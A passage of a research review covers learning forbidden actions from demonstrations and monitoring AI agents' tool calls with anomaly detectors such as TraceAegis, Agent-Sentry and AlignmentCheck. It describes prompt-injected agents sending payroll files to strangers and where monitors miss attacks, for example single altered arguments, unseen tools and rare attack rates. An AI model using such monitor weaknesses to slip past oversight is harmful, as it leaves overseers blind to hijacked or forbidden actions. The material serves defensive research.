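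Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use probabilities instead of certainties. They assume that the expert chooses among the allowed trajectories with probability proportional to e^R, where R is a trajectory's total reward. Suppose an unconstrained expert would pass through some set of states with probability p. Forbidding those states makes every remaining trajectory more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so N demonstrations that all avoid them favor the constraint by a factor of

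1/(1 − p)^N.

Ten claims filed through the form favor a ban on email by a likelihood ratio of 1,024 to 1 if staff would email half of all claims when free to choose. If they would email only 1%, 150 claims filed through the form favor a ban by just 4.5 to 1.

The most likely constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without ruling out a demonstration. This is the earlier rule of accepting every positive and as few unlabeled cases as possible, except that the unlabeled cases are now what a reward-seeking agent would do. With no limit on the candidate constraints, the rule again forbids everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when another would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behavior.

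From recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the method found the obstacle but also marked three free squares as forbidden. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any agent heading for the goal would have made that move even without the ban.

### Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning

A robot can also produce the unlabeled pool by trying to earn more reward than the expert did. Peng and Billard use this approach in Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning (PUCL). Demonstrated states are the positives, and the method repeats these steps:

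1. Train a policy, the rule by which the robot chooses actions, to earn reward while respecting the constraints learned so far.
2. Run the policy from the starting point of each demonstration. Keep the runs that earn more than the matching demonstration, with a margin for an imperfect expert. Their states form the pool.
3. Measure each pool state's average distance to the nearest one to three demonstrated states. States beyond a threshold become reliable negatives.
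4. From each run, add the state closest to these negatives. This helps fill the gap that the threshold leaves when demonstrations pass close to the true boundary.
5. Train a neural network to separate the demonstrated states from the reliable negatives, including those stored in earlier rounds. Store the new negatives and start again.

This two-step method doesn't need the SCAR assumption, which Peng and Billard doubted would hold. It requires only that no state be both allowed and forbidden. This is true by definition if the rule is fixed and depends only on the recorded state, but it fails if the record omits something the rule depends on.

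The distance threshold sets how far the robot may stray from the demonstrations, so a lower threshold is more restrictive. For obstacles, the right threshold is roughly the distance between the demonstrations and the obstacle, which the user may not know. For a simulated cheetah robot with 18 features, Peng and Billard set the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visits are forbidden, which amounts to guessing that π is about 0.2 among those states.

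They compared PUCL with three other methods. The first, MECL, from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to neural networks. The second treats every pool state as negative, and the third is a variant of PUCL that finds reliable negatives with a density model. The overlap score below is the number of points that are both forbidden and marked forbidden, divided by the number that are either.

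| Task | What is forbidden | Demonstrations | PUCL's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target in two dimensions | An irregular obstacle | 4 | Almost no unsafe steps |
| Reach a target in three dimensions | Tall cylinders | 10 | Overlap 0.46, 0.5% of steps unsafe |
| Move at a user's preferred speed | Speeds above hidden limits | 30 | Overlap 0.87, 3.5% of steps unsafe |
| Run as a cheetah robot | The area behind a hidden wall | 30 | Best overlap, second-best safety |

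On the speed task, MECL had an overlap of 0.77 and broke the limits on 28% of steps. On the two-dimensional task, it even marked some demonstrated states as forbidden. Its training pushes every state the policy visits toward "forbidden", so the training signals conflict for states the expert also visits.

PUCL's safety came partly from blocking too much. On the three-dimensional task, it accepted about 6% of forbidden points, but 52% of the points it blocked were actually allowed. A robot arm with open space around an obstacle can take a wider path, but an assistant with only one permitted way to do its job would fail if that way were blocked.

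The demonstrations in these two reaching tasks also came from a simulated expert that had access to the true constraints and had trained on the same reward as the robot. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would learn from people whose goals must be inferred.

### The earlier version and its memory

In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) first tried a version that assumes SCAR. It trains a classifier to separate demonstrated states from pool states, then lowers the cutoff as Elkan and Noto do. Peng and Billard set the cutoff by hand, at 0.2 for two tasks and 0.3 for a third. Training gives the two samples equal total weight, so a cutoff of 0.2 allows a state if it is at least a quarter as common among the demonstrations as in the pool.

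This version introduced the memory to deal with what Peng and Billard call "constraint forgetting". Once the policy learns to avoid a forbidden area, new runs no longer pass through it. The network then gets no new examples from that area and may start to classify it as permitted again. The memory prevents this by storing the states that look most clearly forbidden. The method beat MECL on two tasks, one with a pair of straight walls and one with an irregular obstacle. On a third, where an ant robot had to stay on one side of a wall, the two methods performed about equally.

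Peng and Billard also reran a published comparison in which MECL had seemed to learn better constraints than a plain classifier. They found that the two methods had learned about equally accurate constraints. The plain classifier's robot earned less reward because its penalty for violations kept growing during training, and lowering the cutoff to 0.2 closed the gap. A robot's behavior can therefore be a misleading measure of how well it has learned a constraint.

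### Allowing only mixtures of safe behavior

Inferring that something is forbidden because the expert passed up a reward is risky if the reward is uncertain. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, require only that the demonstrations be safe. Each constraint limits the expected total of something undesirable, such as time spent too close to other cars. They describe each demonstrated policy by its expected feature totals and allow any policy whose totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated ones.

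If two policies stay within a budget, any weighted average of them does too, so every policy in the hull is safe. The hull is also the largest set that anyone could certify as safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside it, some set of budgets fits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. This is the closure rule applied to whole policies.

For half-planes, the hull could keep rejecting nearly every positive because the positives might lie around a circle. A finite number of budgets instead gives a safe region with flat sides and corners. An expert who maximizes a reward that is linear in the features can always do so at a corner, so enough experts with varied goals will reveal all the corners that matter. But with ten budgets and eight features, the number of corners can be on the order of 10,000.

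The guarantee also depends on the features. Suppose one employee attaches payroll files to every email but writes only to colleagues, and another writes only to outsiders but never attaches payroll files. If the features are the share of emails with payroll files and the share sent outside, the midpoint between the two employees is 50% on each. An assistant that sends payroll files to outsiders in half its emails and ordinary files to colleagues in the rest has the same averages, so it falls within the hull and is allowed. Adding a feature for the share of emails that send payroll files to outsiders rules this assistant out, because both employees score zero on it and the assistant scores 50%.

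Lindner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated road intersection, where it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the method couldn't find a policy inside the hull, the car waited at the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. The learned constraints still worked when the task changed from turning left or right to driving straight, and when aggressive drivers replaced cautious ones. Methods that inferred a reward from the demonstrations usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

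### PU learning for imitation

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert without first working out what is forbidden. In adversarial imitation, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's states from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for states that look like the expert's. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, point out that this training treats all of the agent's states as negative examples. That is reasonable while the agent fails at nearly everything, but once many of its runs succeed, the discriminator has to rely on irrelevant details such as lighting to tell them from the expert's.

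Xu and Denil treat the agent's runs as unlabeled and use non-negative PU learning. When a simulated robot arm learned to lift an object from 50 demonstrations, the ordinary discriminator increasingly rejected expert runs that it hadn't trained on. The PU version kept accepting them, and its agent performed almost as well as the expert. On a harder stacking task, the PU version again did much better than the ordinary one but fell short of the expert.

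Xu and Denil kept π fixed, even though the share of successes in the pool rises as the agent improves. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting. The discriminator classified every run as a failure when π was low and as a success when it was high.

Discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning applies the same idea to a fixed set of recordings of mixed quality. The agent copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that look like the expert's. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) describes how the discriminator is trained alongside the agent with a PU loss and takes as input the agent's probability of taking each recorded action. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) instead uses a two-step method that finds examples it can safely treat as negatives, then trains on them.

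*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that weighting demonstrations by their resemblance to the expert's gives too little weight to good actions in situations the expert never encountered. The opposite error is also a problem for permissions. Xu and Denil treat successful runs as positives, so a run that succeeds by a forbidden shortcut may count as one.

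### Learning without forbidden trial runs

PUCL builds its pool by letting the robot try actions that may be forbidden, which is harmless in a simulator but not with a real email account. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses predicted runs instead. Its method learns from the demonstrations how the system responds to actions, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and predicts the results. If a changed run should earn more reward than the expert's, including what it could still earn afterward, the method trains a network to mark that run as forbidden. It also uses the mathematical conditions for a constrained optimum, which roughly imply that if the expert could have gained reward by moving slightly, some constraint must have prevented it.

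In four mazes, the method's average overlap with the true forbidden region was 0.71. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings that may contain violations, scored 0.43. For every method, the test marked the highest-scoring 15% of each maze as forbidden, so it measured how well the methods located the forbidden region but not whether they could estimate its size. On five simulated robots, the new method committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. One ant robot still broke its constraint on about 15 of every 1,000 steps, down from 82.

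Choosing demonstrations carefully can also help. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) generates new demonstrations where the constraint is most uncertain, and reports learning more accurate constraints from far fewer demonstrations.

However, a learned constraint may not carry over to a different robot. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods recover the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than those where it has already happened. For example, a truck ten meters from a wall may be unable to stop in time when a car could. A constraint learned from car drivers would then allow the truck to get too close.

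### When the expert had another reason

The inference from an unused shortcut fails if the expert performed badly. If demonstrations may cost up to 10% more than the best allowed option, Chou and colleagues can be sure that an alternative is forbidden only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1.1. For the ten-minute expense form, that limit is 9.1 minutes, so they can still infer that the two-minute email is forbidden, but not a 9.5-minute alternative. When they used human drivers in a simulator, they gave alternatives close to the demonstrated cost a lower probability of being forbidden. The constraint learned from these drivers had the largest error of all their experiments.

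Zhang and colleagues prove that any alternative with a higher reward than the expert's behavior must break a constraint, but their proof assumes that the expert earns the highest reward possible within the constraints. They don't expect this assumption to hold exactly in practice. An expert may have found the best version of a familiar route and never considered a different one.

Staff may also not know about the shortcut. Let u be the chance that, if the office permits emailed claims, none of the staff know it. The N claims filed through the form then favor a prohibition by a factor of only

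1 / (u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^N).

With u = 0.1 and p = 0.5, ten claims give a factor of 9.9 instead of 1,024, and more claims can never raise it above 10. More demonstrations from the same people don't help, because those people all lack the same knowledge.

Or the staff may have had another goal, such as leaving a clear record. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) estimates the expert's goal and the constraint together, but the user must specify the goal's general form beforehand. In PUCL's speed task, the hidden limits represented a user's preference for slower movement, but the method learned them as prohibitions because it had no way to tell a preference from a rule.

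These mistakes mostly cause false rejections. False acceptances are more likely when a forbidden action offers the expert no advantage. Sending the payroll file to a stranger doesn't help staff finish their work faster, so under this method, the fact that they never do it isn't evidence that it's forbidden. An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page may give the assistant a new goal that the payroll email serves, and the constraints learned from the old goal may not rule out the email.

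## Flagging unusual tool calls from records of normal agent behavior

Staff never email the payroll file to strangers, so a monitor could flag such an email just because it is unusual, without a theory of why staff behave as they do. Computer security researchers tried this idea on ordinary programs in the 1990s.

### Profiling programs by their system calls

A system call is a request from a running program to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the system calls a program makes in normal use, then looked for unfamiliar short patterns in later runs.

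Suppose a normal run makes five calls: read, write, read, read, close. With a window of three calls, the method records which calls come immediately after each call and which come two places later.

| Call | Next call | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| read | write, read, close | read, close |
| write | read | read |

That makes seven entries. A new run of read, write, read, write, close also contains seven pairs, and two of them are missing from the table: a write two places after another write, and a close right after a write. Its mismatch rate is 2/7, or 29%.

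The run "write, read, read, read, close" has no mismatches, although the normal run never contained three reads in a row. A later version of the method would flag the three reads because it stores whole windows instead of pairs. Both versions are forms of the closure rule, where the hypotheses are lists of allowed pairs in the first version and lists of allowed windows in the second.

Forrest and colleagues profiled sendmail, a program that delivers email, using 112 test messages that produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, a profile of about 1,500 entries covered all these calls, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000. Other programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against this profile.

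Successful intrusions into sendmail had mismatch rates of 0.3% to 4.2%. A forwarding loop, in which two accounts keep sending each other the same message by mistake, had a rate of 1.8%, so it looked more abnormal than one of the intrusions.

The method also ignores the arguments of a call, such as which file the program opens. An equivalent monitor for the office would record that the assistant sent an email but not who received it.

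### False alarms

Forrest and colleagues warned that a profile that misses some legitimate behavior will raise false alarms, or false rejections in the terms used here. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behavior from live use as well as test runs.

Most later research used whole windows, and critics faulted the approach for many false alarms. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, found that the choice of version mattered greatly. They trained both versions on 21 days of system calls from a server that looks up internet addresses, then counted false alarms over the next 12 days.

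| Calls in window | False alarms per day, pairs | False alarms per day, whole windows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 9.07 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 34.24 |
| 32 | 7.11 | 1,534 |

The pairs version raises fewer alarms because it accepts more windows. With a window length of six, its profile accepted about 9.4 million different windows, while the other version's accepted 958. On data from a printing program, though, the two had nearly the same false alarm rate at that length. Inoue and Somayaji warn that accepting more windows makes it easier for an attack to pass as normal. Longer windows reduce this risk but cause more false alarms.

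### Profiling an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, requests to outside programs such as a calendar or a payment service. A log of these calls looks much like a log of system calls, but there is less reason to expect stable patterns in it. Forrest and colleagues expected short patterns of system calls to repeat because most programs' code doesn't change, but an agent chooses its steps as it works and may revise its plan after each result (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) are more optimistic about finding stable patterns, because most deployed agents serve a specific purpose and tend to repeat themselves.

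Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, build a profile from normal runs and check new runs for both order and content. One of their test agents directs patients to clinic departments. The system works as follows:

1. Give each tool a level according to when normal runs call it. Tools that appear in either order share a level.
2. Split each run into units that follow the levels. A run that looks up symptoms, analyzes them, and then consults orthopedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
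3. Have a language model summarize the conditions under which each unit occurs, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopedics.
4. Flag a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit. If every unit is familiar, check the conditions, and flag a run that, for example, sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

Their benchmark has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that files purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs have an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half have a familiar order but content that doesn't fit. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy, which imply a test with about 300 normal runs per agent.

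| Detector | Clinic: caught | Clinic: false alarms | Purchasing: caught | Purchasing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 78% | 5% | 76% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the profile | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-27B with the profile | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

The profile helped DeepSeek-V3 catch many more abnormal runs, but the results depend heavily on the language model that writes and applies the conditions. Without splitting runs into units, accuracy with DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent fell from 96.5% to 70.8%.

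Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried the system at a technology company, where it caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that testers had planted. This figure covers only abnormal runs, so it does not measure false alarms.

### What a detector learns from tool-call traffic

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (May 2026) compared two sets of features to find which parts of the record are useful for detecting attacks. The first set was metadata: the tool's name, a numerical code for its arguments, and the length of its response. The second used a pretrained language model to represent the meaning of the arguments and responses. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks.

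As with the one-class benchmarks, the features mattered more than the model. A graph neural network, which treats each session as a set of linked calls, had an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content features. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 with the content features, without using the links between calls.

The study also tested training on normal sessions alone, but only as a first stage before training on labeled attacks. This first stage gave no clear advantage. With all the labels, the AUROC was 0.939 with the first stage and 0.944 without it. With a tenth of the labels, it was 0.686 with the first stage and 0.800 without it. These results don't show how well a detector trained only on normal sessions would do.

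The results also depended on how Zavrak split the data. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can partly memorize the tasks. The alternative is to test only on tasks absent from the training set.

| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

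Even with content features, a single wrong argument was hard to detect. In one test, the detector caught 87% of sessions in which both arguments and responses had changed, but only 37% of those in which only the arguments had changed. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the detector may partly have recognized that model's style.

### When forbidden actions are rare

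*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including the two above. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, the share of abnormal cases ranged from 16.5% to 86.3%. None of the evaluations varied this share.

In real use, forbidden actions may be far rarer. Suppose that an office's assistant takes 100,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is forbidden. A monitor catches 95% of the forbidden actions and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted ones. It then raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only 4.5% of its alarms are correct. In general, if t is the share of forbidden actions that the monitor catches and f is its false rejection rate, the share of correct alarms is

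(1 − π)t / [(1 − π)t + πf].

The monitor's two rates stay the same in every row of this table:

| Share of actions that are forbidden | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 86.3% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 97.9% |
| 16.5% | 90.4% |
| 2% | 49.2% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% |

For half of the alarms in the last row to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,050 permitted actions. If the assistant takes 1,000 actions a day, the original monitor raises about 21 alarms a day, usually with one of them correct. A person might be willing to check 21 actions, but blocking them all automatically is harder to justify. A flagged action still has a 95.5% chance of being permitted, just above the 95% threshold for allowing it when a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection.

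The same calculation applies to the TraceAegis results. With DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent, about 97% of alarms were correct in a test where half the runs were abnormal. If 1 run in 1,000 were abnormal, fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct.

Abbasi and colleagues credit this base-rate effect to Axelsson's 2000 work on intrusion detection, and they measured it for agents. On AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, one of their detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

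The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of normal session. The detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary normal sessions, but 39% of those designed to be harder to classify. At the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alarms would be correct if all normal sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were hard to classify. A false alarm rate measured on routine office work may therefore underestimate the rate during a week of audits and tax filings.

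### New tools and new benchmarks

An agent's tools change as an office adds services. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from their detectors during testing. A neural network that reads the sequence of tool names had an AUROC of 0.936 when no names were hidden and 0.674 when all were. Its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A simpler detector that ignores tool names and uses features such as session length had an AUROC of 0.830 throughout.

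The network failed because its training had included no unknown tools, so its response to them was arbitrary. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed this, keeping the false alarm rate between 5% and 7%. But thresholds could still fail in new domains. A detector that uses the text of each call wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal sessions in familiar domains and 10.6% in one new domain. In another new domain, it caught only 34.5% of attacks.

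Moving to a different benchmark was harder still. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, where their AUROCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.520, about the same as guessing. The same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so they were able to learn the new benchmark.

A likely reason is that the detectors had learned patterns produced by how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, for example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones. A detector that relies on such a pattern will score well on that benchmark but not on others.

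These detectors were trained on attacks as well as normal sessions, and most were the auditors' own designs, so the results don't directly measure how well TraceAegis or other published systems work. Still, given these results, it is risky to assume that a profile from one office will work at another.

One monitor, AlignmentCheck, did carry over. It was trained on neither benchmark and uses a language model to judge whether each action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with one language model and 0.934 with another, though its developers had evaluated it on AgentDojo before, which may have helped. At a 2% attack rate, 10% of its alarms would be correct with the first model and 32% with the second. With the second model, that share fell to 5% on AgentDrift.

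### Unusual is not the same as forbidden

AlignmentCheck compares an action with the user's request, whereas a profile compares it with past behavior. Neither comparison directly tests whether the action is permitted. An office's actions could fall into any of four groups:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the log | Booking a room | Sharing a password with a colleague |
| Rare or absent | The annual tax filing | Sending the payroll file to a stranger |

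A perfect detector of unusual behavior flags everything in the bottom row and nothing in the top row. It stops the payroll email, but it also stops the tax filing and lets the password through. Benchmarks can hide this problem when nearly all their abnormal cases are attacks or obvious mistakes, because the top right cell is then empty.

A log also leaves out things that permission depends on. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a user's grant, which delegates some authority to the agent for a task, from the tools that the agent can call. They give the example of a message waiting to go out when somebody withdraws the approval for it. The tool call is the same, but it is no longer permitted. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a sequence of actions can also break a rule even if each action is permitted individually.

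Past behavior can still help check written rules. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls, then replays earlier customer-service runs to see what each check would have refused. One check would have refused a call that appeared in 49 of 96 successful runs. That is a good reason to look for a mistake in the check, but it doesn't prove there is one, since successful runs can contain forbidden calls.

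Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry first compares an action with the structure of earlier legitimate runs, including where each argument came from. If the result is unclear, it allows arguments that are on a list of known values and come from a trusted source. A language model then compares the remaining actions with the user's request, so a legitimate but new action can still pass.

On two benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of normal runs. If 1 run in 1,000 were an attack, about 2% of the runs it blocked would be attacks. An action can also match the user's request without being permitted, since a user can ask for something that the office forbids.

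### Learning permissions from approvals and logs

Recorded decisions are more direct evidence of permission than recorded behavior. *VEPA* (2026) traces one line of research on inferring access rules from logs back to Xu and Stoller's work in 2014. A central concern with sparse logs is that the inferred rules will permit too much. VEPA updates an agent's rules as new cases arrive. A language model proposes each change, and a separate program verifies it and replays old cases to check that it doesn't undo earlier correct decisions.

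*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* predicts whether users will let an agent share their data. It used 7,563 decisions by 181 people, with 5,244 approvals and 2,319 refusals. Its best model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. The model granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused and denied 14.8% of those they had approved.

The model was 66.9% accurate when it had none of a user's past decisions. Permitting every request would have been 69.3% accurate, because users approved most requests, but it would also have granted every request they refused. Giving the model answers to between one and four earlier queries raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. When it decided only the cases where it was most confident, it was 94.4% accurate but left about three quarters of the decisions to the user.

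Some people were much harder to predict than others. One participant usually shared travel and fitness data but refused to share finance and shopping data, and the model was right only 49% of the time. It seems to have applied this person's habits in one area to the other. This kind of error is a particular risk for an office whose rules differ between departments.

A model that accurately predicts users' approvals can also reproduce their mistakes. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) collected 14,682 decisions about smartphone apps, along with short statements of users' privacy preferences. Giving a language model these statements made it agree with users more often, but its decisions could be less safe when it followed the statements strictly, because users tend to grant too much access.

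Having people write their own rules doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some relied on an automated review by a model, and some wrote policies in advance. The written policies blocked less overreach by the agent than either of the other methods.
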